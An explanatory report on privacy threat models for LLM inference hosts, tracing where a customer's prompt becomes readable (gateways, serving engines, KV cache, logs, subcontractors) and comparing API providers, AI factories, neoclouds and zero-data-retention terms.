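# Threat Models for AI Inference Hosts

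## What happens to a prompt on someone else's servers

Most organisations that use a large language model have someone else run it. They send text over the internet to an inference host, meaning the organisation and machines that run a trained model on a customer's input, and the host sends back an answer. The host may be the company that made the model, a state-backed computing centre, a telecoms operator serving several firms, or a GPU rental company (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic). In every case the text leaves the customer's premises. A threat model for an inference host sets out what the customer could then lose, to whom, and how.

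Suppose an employee at an insurer sends a model a 6,000-token file to get a summary of a disputed claim. A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which a model reads text. At about four characters per token, the file is about 24 kilobytes. It contains the claimant's diagnosis and, in a forwarded email, the password to the insurer's claims database. The insurer knows about the diagnosis and has legal duties concerning it. Unlike the diagnosis, the password could be changed in a minute, but nobody remembers that it is in the file.

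### Why the host has to read the file

Ordinary encryption protects data at rest and in transit, but not in use. Data at rest sits on a disk, and a thief who takes the disk gets only scrambled bytes. Data in transit crosses a network, usually encrypted with TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser). Data in use is being processed. Jang explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a computer has to decrypt data to work with it, so the readable version stays in working memory for as long as the work lasts.

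A language model turns the prompt into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, the billions of values fixed in training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security firm and a model maker, states that this computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on numbers that stay encrypted throughout, but the white paper sets it aside as too immature for inference at scale. Vendors use the term "encryption in use" for special hardware that decrypts the data only inside memory that the operator's software can't access.

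Without such hardware, plaintext (data in readable form) has to exist on the host. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, described messages to language models as plain text in the cloud that could be inspected or stored. A host's claim of encryption "at rest and in transit" may therefore be true, but it doesn't cover the time when the model is processing the prompt.

### From the gateway to the GPU

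The insurer's computer opens a TLS connection and sends the file. The connection ends at a gateway, the first server that accepts requests, which may not belong to the company named on the contract. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* names Cloudflare as the content delivery network for its API, with processing at the data centre closest to the user. Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of servers that sit between websites and their visitors. Its chief executive, Prince (2025), wrote in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that every request first terminates at the company's TLS layer and then flows into its proxy. Terminating TLS means decrypting the traffic, so by that description the claims file first becomes plaintext on a machine run by Cloudflare, a company the insurer did not choose.

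After a second outage, in December 2025, Cloudflare (2025) explained that when a customer uses its firewall, the proxy holds the plaintext body of each request in memory and analyses it. The proxy had been able to hold up to 128 kilobytes of each body, and the company was raising that limit to 1 megabyte. The whole claims file fits under either limit.

The prompt next reaches the host's own gateway. *Securing HTTPRoutes*, from the manual for OKD, an open-source platform for running server software, describes two arrangements. With edge termination, the gateway decrypts traffic and passes it on unencrypted, which is faster. With re-encryption, it encrypts the traffic again before sending it to the next server. The gateway holds plaintext either way, and it often has to, because the common request format puts the name of the requested model in the body, next to the prompt. Google Cloud's *Configure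 Body-Based Routing* describes a component that reads the body to find that name. Another component then picks a server. In Red Hat's *How llm-d routes model inference traffic* (2026), that choice depends on the length of each server's queue and what is already in its cache.

The chosen server runs a serving engine, the program that loads the model and feeds requests through it. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, traces a request through one widely used engine. The engine first splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. This doesn't protect the prompt, since anyone with the vocabulary can reverse it. The request then waits in a queue until a scheduler admits it to a batch. For speed, the engine joins the tokens of all the requests in the batch into one long sequence, and uses masks in the computation to keep each request from drawing on the others. The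 GPU may therefore process the claims file in the same operation as a stranger's prompt.

On the GPU, the model first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that the prompt, the weights and the intermediate results all pass through GPU memory, so protecting the main processor alone would not be enough. The engine converts the output tokens into text and sends the text back through the same chain of gateways, so a summary that repeats the diagnosis is readable at every point where the file was readable.

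Large models run across several machines, and the links between them are another place where prompts can be exposed. According to vLLM's *Security*, the engine's official documentation, all traffic between machines is insecure by default, and the operator must put those machines on an isolated network. Some people, including the engine's own developers, have paid too little attention to that isolation. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202*, an entry in the public register of software flaws, describes a version that broadcast internal traffic on every network interface of the machine, so anyone who could reach the network could read other people's inference requests.

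### The KV cache

A model uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. Every layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. It compares the current token with the keys of earlier tokens to calculate how much each one matters, then adds up their values in that proportion. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the engine stores them in what is called the KV cache.

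Suppose the insurer's model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values), 128 numbers per head, and 2 bytes per number. The leading 2 below stands for the pair, one key and one value:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

The cache for 6,000 tokens is therefore about 1.97 gigabytes, roughly 80,000 times the size of the original 24-kilobyte text. A 500-token answer adds another 164 megabytes. The cache grows in proportion to the text, and *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) puts it at tens of gigabytes per session for long documents and conversations.

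The cache's size matters for security because it gives operators a reason to move the cache. They may run prefill on one machine and decode on another and send the cache between them, or move it to cheaper memory. The cache can also remain after the answer is finished. The engine that Gordic describes stores it in blocks of 16 tokens, 375 of them for the claims file. When the request ends, the blocks return to a pool, but their contents stay valid until the engine needs the space, so that a later prompt with the same opening can reuse them. The index to those blocks includes the token numbers, which can be converted back into the text.

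*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with the cached keys and values could recover the file if they also had the model's weights. The paper's most general attack guesses the text one token at a time. The attacker runs a copy of the model on each candidate for the first token and compares the resulting keys with the stolen ones. The right token stands out because its keys nearly match, so the attacker fixes that token and moves to the next. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, recovering the 6,000-token claims file would take at most 6,000 × 100,000 = 600 million trials. Guessing the whole text at once could take up to 100,000⁶⁰⁰⁰ trials, which is infeasible.

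Luo and colleagues tested this on real chat prompts with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and needed only a single layer's cache to recover text. When they first calibrated the attack on their own prompts, the similarity between recovered and original text was at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect match) on every open-weight model for which they had the exact weights. Without calibration, the scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.92. When they had only the base version of a fine-tuned model, the calibrated attack scored 0.89 on the first layer but 0.26 on a middle one, which is rather weaker than the paper's description of it as "highly effective". The attack failed when they used the weights of an unrelated model.

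The insurer's 80-layer model is bigger than any of these, so each guess takes more compute, but the method is the same. The attackers' shortcut of trying probable tokens first and dropping improbable ones might miss a random password, but a full search would not skip it. An outsider who steals a closed model's cache probably can't recover the text without the weights, which the host already has. The KV cache therefore deserves the same protection as the text, but Luo and colleagues report that operators almost always process, transmit and store it in plaintext because encrypting gigabytes would slow the service too much.

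### Copies that outlast the answer

The operator decides whether the serving engine logs prompts, and a customer cannot tell from outside whether it does. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists request logging as an option that is off by default. It used to be on by default. In a user forum thread, *No Received request after vllm v0.10.2*, someone asks why the log lines have disappeared and learns that the default has changed.

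Abuse checks also make copies. Many providers run automatic classifiers over prompts and answers. When OpenAI's models flag content as a breach of its policies, OpenAI may share samples with outside firms that help with the review, including TaskUs in the Philippines and Accenture in the Philippines, Canada and the United States. Its terms limit this sharing to flagged content and to the period of the review. A classifier could flag a claims file about an assault or an overdose, and a person in another country may then read it.

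Serving a prompt can leave copies of it in memory that no one decided to make. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, planted a random marker in each prompt, ran the model, and then searched the serving program's memory. They found the prompts there, because the program had made several copies during ordinary handling and freed that memory without wiping it. Deliberate wiping reduced the residue but did not remove all of it. They tested consumer software on personal computers, so their results do not measure any cloud host. However, server programs copy and free memory in much the same way, so at least some of them probably leave as much behind.

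### The layers under the model

Several layers of software sit between the serving engine and the hardware, and an administrator of a lower layer can usually inspect the layers above it.

A container is a package of software that runs isolated from other containers on the same machine but shares an operating system with them. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor is the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines and gives each its share of memory. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold, whether or not they deserve that trust.

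*OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential model serving, separates two cases. A provider that runs its own servers can read all inference data because it controls both the hardware and the software. If the provider rents virtual machines from a cloud company, that company can also read the data by examining the machines' memory from the underlying host. OpenAI lists six such infrastructure companies for its API: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. When an insurer sends claims through an ordinary API, the trusted computing base for keeping them private therefore includes the delivery network, the gateways, the engine, the hypervisor and everyone with administrator rights to any of them.

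### Assets, adversaries, powers, properties

A threat model lists the assets, the adversaries who might go after them, what each adversary can do, and the properties to protect. The insurer's assets are the diagnosis, the password and the summary it will act on. The password puts much more than one file at risk, because whoever reads it can try to get into the whole database.

Security traditionally has three properties. Confidentiality means that only the intended parties can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the computation. vLLM's server, for instance, has a command for replacing the model's weights that requires no API key, so an intruder who could reach it might change what the model writes about a claim without reading any claims. Availability means that the service works when the customer needs it. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file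 crashed Cloudflare's proxy without any attacker's involvement, and SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reported the resulting outages.

The conclusions depend on which powers the threat model grants to each party. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to hide prompts from a cloud provider, assumes the provider is "honest-but-curious", meaning it follows the protocol faithfully but reads whatever it can. The paper's reason is that customers would leave a provider they caught tampering. This is a fair argument about company policy, but it has little bearing on a disgruntled administrator or a government order, and it works only if someone would notice the tampering. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is more careful and considers each party separately. It trusts whoever runs the launch environment,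 the network and the storage for availability and correct operation, but requires that the same party not see model keys or decrypted memory.

Six types of adversary cover the cases that matter for inference hosts. They are defined more by their powers than by their motives, so one person can fill two roles. For example, an intruder with an administrator's stolen login has the powers of staff.

- The outside intruder has no legitimate access. This adversary scans networks, exploits flaws such as the broadcasting socket in vLLM, and uses stolen credentials.
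- The fellow tenant is another customer on the same infrastructure, who can send requests to the same engine, time the replies and, on rented machines, run code of their own next door.
- The operator's staff administer the machines. They can inspect memory, switch on logging or copy a disk, and on an ordinary host no technical barrier stops all of them.
- The model maker holds the weights and decides how the model behaves. Sometimes it is also the operator and sees every prompt. Where someone else runs the model, it may see none, though the insurer still depends on what it built.
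- The state with legal power can order a host to hand over data or to start keeping it. It needs no technical skill, and it can obtain only what the host is able to read.
- The person with physical access may be a technician, a burglar or someone in the supply chain. Disk encryption defeats this adversary when the loot is a disk from a rack, and does nothing against a probe on the memory of a running machine.

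## Four kinds of inference host and who controls each

An enterprise that knows its possible adversaries must also find out which of them are already inside the host it plans to use. The usual names for hosts are only a rough guide because they refer to different kinds of things. An LLM provider API is a service, an AI factory is a site and a neocloud is a company, so a single server can belong to all three.

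### Where the names come from

An LLM provider API is a network service through which the maker of a language model runs it for customers. The maker chooses the model version, runs the serving engine and charges by the token. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek sell access this way. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so customers can use other hosts instead. Saturn Cloud's *Inference Provider Comparison Report*, a mid-2026 survey by a company that sells software for running models on rented GPUs, lists DeepSeek's own API as the cheapest source of its V4 Pro model. According to the survey, DeepSeek processes and stores the data in China under its privacy policy, and customers have no option to avoid storage.

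A neocloud is a new kind of cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs (Patel and Nishball, 2024). The word comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, credit a colleague there with coining it around October 2024. They have an interest in crediting their own firm, but Equinix, which leases data-centre space to several neoclouds, also dates the word to late 2024 in *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025). Patel and Nishball's *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* named Crusoe, Nebius, Lambda Labs and CoreWeave as the giants, and distinguished them from brokers, who match customers with GPUs but own none.

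CoreWeave is the largest neocloud. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reported third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year, and a net loss of $709 million. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) puts its order backlog at about $132.5 billion. Even so, CoreWeave had lost more than 40% of its market value in a month, and some of its bonds were yielding over 16%. Lenders' doubts bear on availability, since a tenant needs its host to stay in business, but they don't expose prompts. Nebius, which separated from the internet company Yandex N.V. in 2024, is the other neocloud that matters most here, because it both rents out GPUs and sells model output by the token.

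NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs in question, promotes the term "AI factory" in its product designs. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* applies the term to an installation that may be shared or private, so a buyer can't tell from the term alone who owns or runs the installation.

The European Union gave the same two words a legal meaning in June 2024, when it amended the regulation governing EuroHPC, the public body that funds Europe's supercomputers. The definition in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)29* (2024) covers an entity that provides a computing service built around a supercomputer optimised for AI, or the AI section of one. These are the clearest examples of a sovereign AI factory, meaning a large AI computing site that a state sponsors or designates so that work stays under national law and control. (In this case a group of states does so.)

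They don't suit the insurer with the claims file well, though. The regulation describes the machines as designed primarily for training, and EuroHPC JU (2024) said the factories would support users who want to train models in Europe, including start-ups, smaller firms, universities and public bodies. A company that trains a model there may then run it elsewhere.

The EU's planned "gigafactories" would each have more than 100,000 advanced chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI factory (Council of the EU, 2025). In November 2026, at least one likely bidder was still resisting the EU's tender. Bernhard reported in *Ausverkauft* that Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, had set conditions for taking part because the tender promised too little use of the machines.

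Deutsche Telekom runs the best-known shared AI factory, an AI computing site that an operator runs for several customer organisations. Its Industrial AI Cloud opened in Munich in February 2026 with nearly 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs, and its customers include Siemens and Daimler Truck. Kühn reported in *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich* that customers were using just over a third of its capacity at the opening. By November the first stage was full, and Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München* reported that the company was doubling the number of chips for just under €250 million.

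Deutsche Telekom's Munich site belongs with the shared AI factories, although Telekom calls it sovereign and federal ministers have spoken at its events. *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*, published by Telekom, states that the company built the site independently of the EU's gigafactory project, and Bavaria's premier praised it as an investment without state money. Patel and Nishball would probably have classified it as a neocloud, since they counted regional "sovereign AI" providers outside the United States and China as a type of neocloud. They also described clusters that venture capital firms set up for the start-ups they invest in, such as Andromeda. These are shared AI factories by the definition above, though nobody markets them that way.

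### Eight layers of control

It is more useful to ask who holds each part of the host. theCUBE Research's *The Sovereignty Litmus Test* lists five similar questions: who can compel access, who holds administrator rights, who keeps the keys, who controls the supply of hardware and software, and who can switch the service off. The article concludes that customers should own everything themselves. Its author discloses owning a firm that builds systems for customers who want to do so, which is a reason to be wary of that conclusion, but the questions are good ones for any buyer.

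The table below divides a host into eight layers. Firmware is the software built into chips and circuit boards, and it starts before the operating system. Host software means the operating system, the hypervisor and the tools that assign machines to tenants. Serving software means the gateway and the engine. The neocloud column assumes bare metal, which means the operator rents a whole physical server to one tenant and runs no virtualisation layer on it. The entries show the usual arrangement, but a contract can change most of them.

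| Layer | LLM provider API | Sovereign AI factory | Shared AI factory | Neocloud, bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Cloud company, landlord or model maker | Public computing centre | Operator or data-centre partner | Landlord or neocloud |
| Hardware and firmware | Cloud company or model maker | Public owner | Operator | Neocloud |
| Host software | Model maker or cloud company | Computing centre | Operator | Tenant |
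| Serving software | Model maker | Centre or tenant | Operator, software partner or tenant | Tenant |
| Model weights | Model maker | Tenant, for a model it trained | Whoever supplies the model | Tenant, for an open model |
| Logs | Model maker and its subcontractors | Centre and tenant | Operator, partner and tenant | Tenant for prompts, neocloud for machine data |
| Encryption keys | Model maker, by default | Centre, by default | Operator, by default | Tenant |
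| Owning company | Model maker | State or public body | Operator's parent company | Neocloud |

Chip makers write the firmware for every kind of host in the table, so a buyer depends on them whichever host it chooses. The row on keys covers only the keys that encrypt stored data. theCUBE Research notes that in most managed services, customers do not hold their own keys by default.

An adversary is inside a host if its ordinary role already gives it a place on the machines, in the building or in the chain of command. The outside intruder is never inside, and whether each of the other five adversaries is inside depends on the host.

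An ordinary LLM provider API involves all five parties. The same company makes the model and operates the service, so there is no separate operator to act as a check on the maker. If the maker rents virtual machines from a cloud company, that company's staff are involved too. Other customers are fellow tenants, the data center landlord's technicians can touch the servers, and at least one state can give the company orders.

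The state that sponsors a sovereign AI factory also has legal power over it. This may suit an insurer that fears foreign courts, but it does not protect the insurer from the sponsoring state. The centre's administrators, technicians and other users, which may include university groups and start-ups, are also insiders. When the tenant brings its own weights, the model maker is an outsider whose only influence is through whatever it built into them.

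Three companies supply parts of the Munich factory. Polarise (2025), the data-centre partner, described itself as responsible for the specialised infrastructure up to the rack. T-Systems, a Telekom subsidiary, runs the infrastructure and the platform, and the software company SAP supplies business applications. A customer that uses all of these has to consider three sets of staff with different levels of access. An electrician working for Polarise can touch a server, while a T-Systems administrator can probably read its memory. The other tenants are mostly companies and institutions from the same region, a narrower group than the customers of a public API, and some will be competitors.

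On a neocloud's bare metal, the tenant installs and runs the host software, so there is no hypervisor through which the neocloud's staff could read memory. The staff can still manage each server through its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for starting, monitoring and repairing the server remotely. Patel and Nishball explain that operators connect these controllers to a separate management network and use it to reinstall operating systems. Whoever controls that network can wipe or restart a machine without a login on it.

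The neocloud may also have a login if it prepared the cluster before handing it over. Nanos and colleagues describe a neocloud whose key gave it full administrator rights on every server. A buyer of bare metal should therefore ask who installed the system and remove any accounts it doesn't recognise.

Neoclouds often house their hosts in buildings that belong to someone else. Equinix says that six leading neoclouds, including CoreWeave and Nebius, all have a presence in its data centres. In Computer Weekly's *Weighing up the enterprise risks of neocloud providers*, Kevin Restivo of the property consultancy CBRE says that neoclouds typically sign shorter leases than hyperscalers. The people with physical access to a host could therefore change during a customer's contract, even if the provider stays the same.

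If the tenant rents virtual machines rather than bare metal, the neocloud controls part of the host software instead of the tenant, and its staff can read the claims file from the layer below the virtual machine. The company and the building may be the same in both cases.

### Hyperscalers and the company's own data centre

Hyperscalers and their model services are easy to confuse with these four kinds of host. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Each of these three sells a service that runs models from many makers (Amazon Bedrock, Azure AI Foundry and Google Vertex AI). Unlike with an LLM provider API, the seller need not have made the model. Uptime Institute's *Neoclouds* (2025) describes neoclouds as commodity players that compete mainly on GPU price, while hyperscalers sell a wide range of managed services.

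That breadth affects the threat model. If the insurer already keeps its claims database with Amazon, a request to Bedrock goes to a company it already trusts with the same diagnosis. Saturn Cloud points out that the customer can also keep its existing access controls and private network. Sending the file to a separate model maker adds another company, with its own staff and subcontractors. Bedrock doesn't have this advantage if the database is stored elsewhere.

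A hyperscaler may not own the hardware it uses. Patel and Nishball estimate that Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on GPU capacity from neoclouds in 2024, despite having its own data centres.

In its own data centre, the insurer controls the building, the servers, the host software, the serving software, the logs and the keys. It shares the servers with no other company, and its own employees run them, though some may be disgruntled. The insurer still depends on the firmware and the model it was given, and it is subject to the law of the country it is in.

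Vendors sometimes stretch this category to include rented servers. Saturn Cloud says that prompts "never leave your infrastructure" when a team hosts a model itself, and it recommends self-hosting on a neocloud for customers with strict data-control needs. "Your infrastructure" here includes servers that CoreWeave or Nebius owns and keeps in a third company's building. The insurer gains a lot of control by running its own serving software on rented bare metal, but it still sends the claims file off its premises.

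### Cases that cross the categories

**A model maker's API on rented machines.** The biggest model makers, at least, now normally run their APIs on rented machines. OpenAI lists six infrastructure suppliers, including CoreWeave, and IDC (2026), a market research firm, describes Anthropic as relying heavily on Amazon and Google. *The 7 Biggest Reveals in SpaceX's IPO Filing* (Weinberg and Wayt) reports that Anthropic has since agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two data centres in Memphis, Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX also develops AI models, so it competes with Anthropic.

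Ownership can be even more complicated. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a series on the company's finances, describes a separate entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, with about $35 billion of debt. It also notes that either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement on ninety days' notice, which could affect availability if Anthropic could not move the work elsewhere.

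A neocloud that rents machines to a model maker has less control over them than an ordinary cloud company would. Nanos and colleagues report that the leading AI laboratories rent bare metal and generally allow a neocloud's staff only read-only access to the neocloud's own systems. The model maker then controls the host software, serving software, weights and logs, while the neocloud controls the building and the hardware. This arrangement still counts as an LLM provider API, but the people with physical access now include employees of a company with which the insurer has no contract. The insurer can't tell from the size of a rental deal where its own request will run, or even whether the rented machines serve customers or train new models.

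**A neocloud that also sells tokens.** Nebius rents out an H100, a common NVIDIA GPU, for about $3.85 an hour. It also runs a service called Token Factory, where it operates the serving engine and charges by the token. This makes a large difference to the claims file, because a bare-metal tenant runs the engine and decides what to log, whereas a Token Factory customer leaves both to Nebius. If a tenant moves from bare metal to Token Factory and keeps the same hardware and model, Nebius takes control of five of the eight layers: host software, serving software, weights, logs and keys.

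Most customers pay by the token because it is cheaper. In Saturn Cloud's report, a dedicated server with eight H100s costs roughly $15,000 to $18,000 a month and tokens cost $0.16 per million, so the server becomes the cheaper choice at around 100 billion tokens a month. Saturn Cloud puts the crossover at 90 to 110 million, which is too low by a factor of a thousand, since 100 million tokens cost only $16. The insurer would have to submit some 15 million claims files a month to reach 100 billion tokens, so it would be renting bare metal almost entirely for the extra control.

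A token seller may itself be a tenant. Nanos and colleagues found a prominent one on a neocloud's shared machines, serving the public both directly and through a router, a service that passes requests to one of many hosts. The threat model for the seller's users therefore includes the neocloud's staff and its other tenants, even if those users have never heard of the neocloud.

Deutsche Telekom's Munich factory is a national facility, but it runs on American chips and is managed with foreign software. vCluster Labs' *vCluster Automates Private AI Cloud Services on Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud* (2026) announces that the company helped Telekom put NVIDIA's DSX OS into operation there, so that customers could have private clouds on the shared site. Converge Digest's *Deutsche Telekom expands sovereign Industrial AI Cloud* (2026) reports that T-Systems will also offer, host and operate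 the AI platform of ServiceNow, an American business software company.

Writing software and operating it confer different powers. If only T-Systems staff can log in, a foreign supplier's influence comes through the updates it ships. T-Systems can test each update before installing it, though it can't delay security fixes for long. If the supplier has a remote administrator account, its engineers can do whatever the operator's staff can, wherever the building is. Either arrangement may be marketed as "sovereign", so the insurer should ask who has remote administrator accounts and who approves updates.

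Replacing the suppliers takes longer. Germany's digital minister has said the factory will in future also use chips from Sparxity, a Dresden start-up, but the current expansion consists of more NVIDIA chips.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is sold both by its maker and by other companies, because anyone may run it. If the insurer uses DeepSeek's own API, the company that trained the model also receives the diagnosis and the password. If the insurer uses Nebius, DeepSeek receives neither and can influence the model only through what it trained into the weights. At the list prices in Saturn Cloud's survey, a 6,000-token file with a 500-token answer costs about 0.3 cents with DeepSeek and 1.2 cents with Nebius, not counting reasoning tokens. For less than a cent more per file, the insurer can change the operator, the applicable law and the storage terms while keeping the same model.

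It is harder for outsiders to tell who controls the host when the model is closed. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude both directly and through hyperscalers. A hyperscaler that offers a closed model must either run weights supplied by the maker, let the maker run the serving software in the hyperscaler's cloud, or pass requests on to the maker. The maker's staff might have no access to prompts in the first arrangement and full access in the last. All three could appear under the same product name in the same console, so the customer needs to find out who operates the endpoint, which may not be the company that bills them.

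When **a proprietary model runs on the customer's own machines**, the maker's secrets are at risk along with the customer's. NVIDIA's design uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or machine whose memory the operator's software cannot read. The model arrives encrypted. The hardware produces signed evidence of what software it has loaded, and a checking service compares that evidence with an approved list. A key service releases the key to the weights into the protected memory only after this check. NVIDIA presents this as an answer to distrust among model owners, data owners and infrastructure providers.

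The insurer owns the building and the servers but can't inspect the weights, and perhaps not the program that runs them. The maker now has to defend against the insurer's administrators, who are the operator's staff in this arrangement. The insurer, in turn, has the maker's code running next to its claims database. Because the insurer controls the network, it can stop that code from sending anything out except the messages needed to obtain its key. If the maker runs the key service, it can refuse the key the next time the model starts. On most rows of the table, this arrangement is as private as the insurer's own data centre, but the insurer depends on the maker in some of the ways it would with an API.

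### Whether the label predicts the risk

The label is a poor predictor of who can read the claims file. Nebius has one label but two very different sets of insiders. A Nebius token service, an open model on Amazon Bedrock and a hosted application in the Munich factory have three different labels, but in each the customer sends plaintext to serving software that someone else operates, so their administrators have much the same opportunities to read it.

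For the bottom row of the table, the label is some evidence of who owns the host, which governments can pressure that owner and how stable its funding is. An insurer choosing between Deutsche Telekom and CoreWeave would be right to consider those differences, but it can't infer from them whether an engineer can open the file.

The account of control identifies people who could read the data, but gives little information about how well a host restrains them. Nanos and colleagues tested 25 neoclouds and found large differences in how careful they were. The account also depends on facts that hosts don't always disclose, such as which supplier's machines handle a particular request. If the insurer can't find out, it has to assume that any supplier on the host's list might be involved.

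If the insurer can ask a host only three questions, it should ask who administers the host software, who runs the serving engine and who keeps the logs. People in these roles can read the diagnosis and the password remotely.

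## What a promise not to keep data covers

Model makers specify in their contracts who keeps the logs and for how long. The strongest term they offer is zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and responses after the provider has served a request. Whether ZDR can keep an insurer's claims file from leaking depends on what it adds to the ordinary terms and what it leaves out.

### The ordinary terms for business customers

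OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise not to train models on a business customer's API data without the customer's permission. *Your data* dates OpenAI's rule to 1 March 2023, and *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* applies Google's commitment to every model the company manages. These promises are separate from any promise about storage, so a provider can keep a prompt for a month and let an employee read it without ever training on it.

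Providers store prompts mostly to look for abuse. By default, OpenAI logs all API use for up to 30 days, and the logs may include prompts and responses. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives deletion within 30 days as the standard for the API, but its *API and data retention* describes conversation content as not retained by default, except with certain new models. The insurer should assume 30 days of retention unless its contract is clearer.

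Google's terms depend on the service. On the Gemini Developer API, Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days, according to its *Usage policies*. On Google Cloud, Google may log a prompt for up to 90 days if its classifiers flag it as suspicious, but customers that have negotiated a master agreement instead of accepting the standard online terms are exempt by default.

| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Google Cloud, Gemini models |
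|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Only if the customer opts in | Only with express permission | Only with permission or instruction |
| Ordinary storage | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Caches, up to 24 hours |
| Flagged content | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years, and scores up to 7 | Up to 90 days, on online terms |
| Human review | Flagged content, sometimes by outside firms | Flagged content | Flagged prompts, on online terms |
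| Route to ZDR | OpenAI's approval | Anthropic's approval, per organisation | The customer's contract and settings |

These retention terms make little sense when the insurer rents bare metal from a neocloud, because any prompt logs there are the tenant's own. Infrastructure contracts typically make the tenant responsible for its content and for deleting it. The clauses that matter to the insurer cover administrator logins, copies of disks, and wiping the server before the next tenant gets it. If the insurer instead buys tokens from the same neocloud, it needs the same retention terms as it would from a model maker.

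At the shared AI factory in Munich, T-Systems and SAP could each keep their own logs. For a shared factory like this, a retention clause in the operator's contract is of limited use unless it also covers the software partners that handle prompts.

### The argument for relying on ZDR

"We have ZDR, so our prompt cannot leak" is true only if all of the following are true:

1. The request goes to an endpoint that the agreement covers. (An endpoint is a web address where an API accepts one kind of request.)
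2. Every company on the path is bound by the same undertaking.
3. The software does what the policy describes.
4. The request triggers no exception.
5. No court orders the provider to preserve data.
6. No intruder copies the text while the host is processing it.

### Which requests the agreement covers

OpenAI applies ZDR endpoint by endpoint. It covers ordinary chat requests but not file uploads, batches, fine-tuning or stored conversations, whose content OpenAI may keep until the customer deletes it. Suppose the insurer's staff summarise claims one at a time under ZDR, and then a developer moves the work to the batch endpoint to run overnight. OpenAI now stores the same files on its servers, although the contract has not changed.

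Anthropic has a similar list of exclusions. It keeps batches for 29 days and data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days. It says it does not block these features for ZDR customers, and it treats using one as a choice to step outside the arrangement. Customers that have set up their accounts for HIPAA, the American law on health information, get an error message when they try most ineligible features. So Anthropic could presumably block ineligible features for ZDR customers too, which would catch the developer's mistake.

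Google leaves more of the work to the customer. To get ZDR on Google Cloud, the insurer has to turn off one API's default storage of conversations. It also has to avoid grounding answers in Google Search or Google Maps, because Google keeps the queries for up to three days or the prompts for 30, and the customer can't turn this off. On the Gemini Developer API, Google handles requests for ZDR project by project. Google's *Data logging and sharing* adds that a separate log, meant for the customer's own use, is on by default for projects created since 26 October 2026. A new project may therefore keep prompts that an older one did not.

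The three companies also mean different things by "zero" for the KV cache, the intermediate values from which Luo and colleagues recovered prompts. Anthropic holds these values in memory and deletes them soon after the cache expires. OpenAI may store them encrypted on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours, and considers this compatible with ZDR. Google may write them to disk for up to 24 hours when memory runs short, encrypted with its own key, and tells customers who can't accept storage at rest to switch this off. The encryption doesn't protect the insurer against the provider, which has the key.

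### Whether everyone on the path is bound

A ZDR agreement binds the company that signs it, and for the same model that company can differ depending on which service the customer uses. Anthropic is the data processor (the company that handles data on a customer's behalf) for its own API, for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, and for one of two versions of Claude on Google Cloud. The cloud company is the processor for the other Google version and for Amazon Bedrock, and its terms apply there. An employee choosing between the two Google versions may not realise that the choice determines which company's terms apply.

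Routers add one or more companies that handle the data. Vercel, which runs the AI Gateway router, deletes prompts and responses from its own systems once a request is complete and has ZDR agreements with specific model providers. However, it describes each provider's ZDR status as self-reported, and by default its router ignores retention policies when picking a host.

The model's tools can also send text elsewhere. OpenAI warns that MCP servers, which are outside services a model can call to get information or take actions, keep data under their own policies. If the model looks up the claimant's medication in an outside database, the database's operator receives at least the name of the drug.

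### Whether the software follows the policy

A customer can't see whether a host has deleted its data. The insurer could plant a unique string in a prompt and watch for it to turn up elsewhere, but its absence would not prove that the host had deleted the prompt. Hosts can also break a promise by accident, for instance by leaving prompts in freed memory, as Ibrahim and colleagues found. Special hardware can let the customer check part of what the software does, but most API customers rely on the provider's word.

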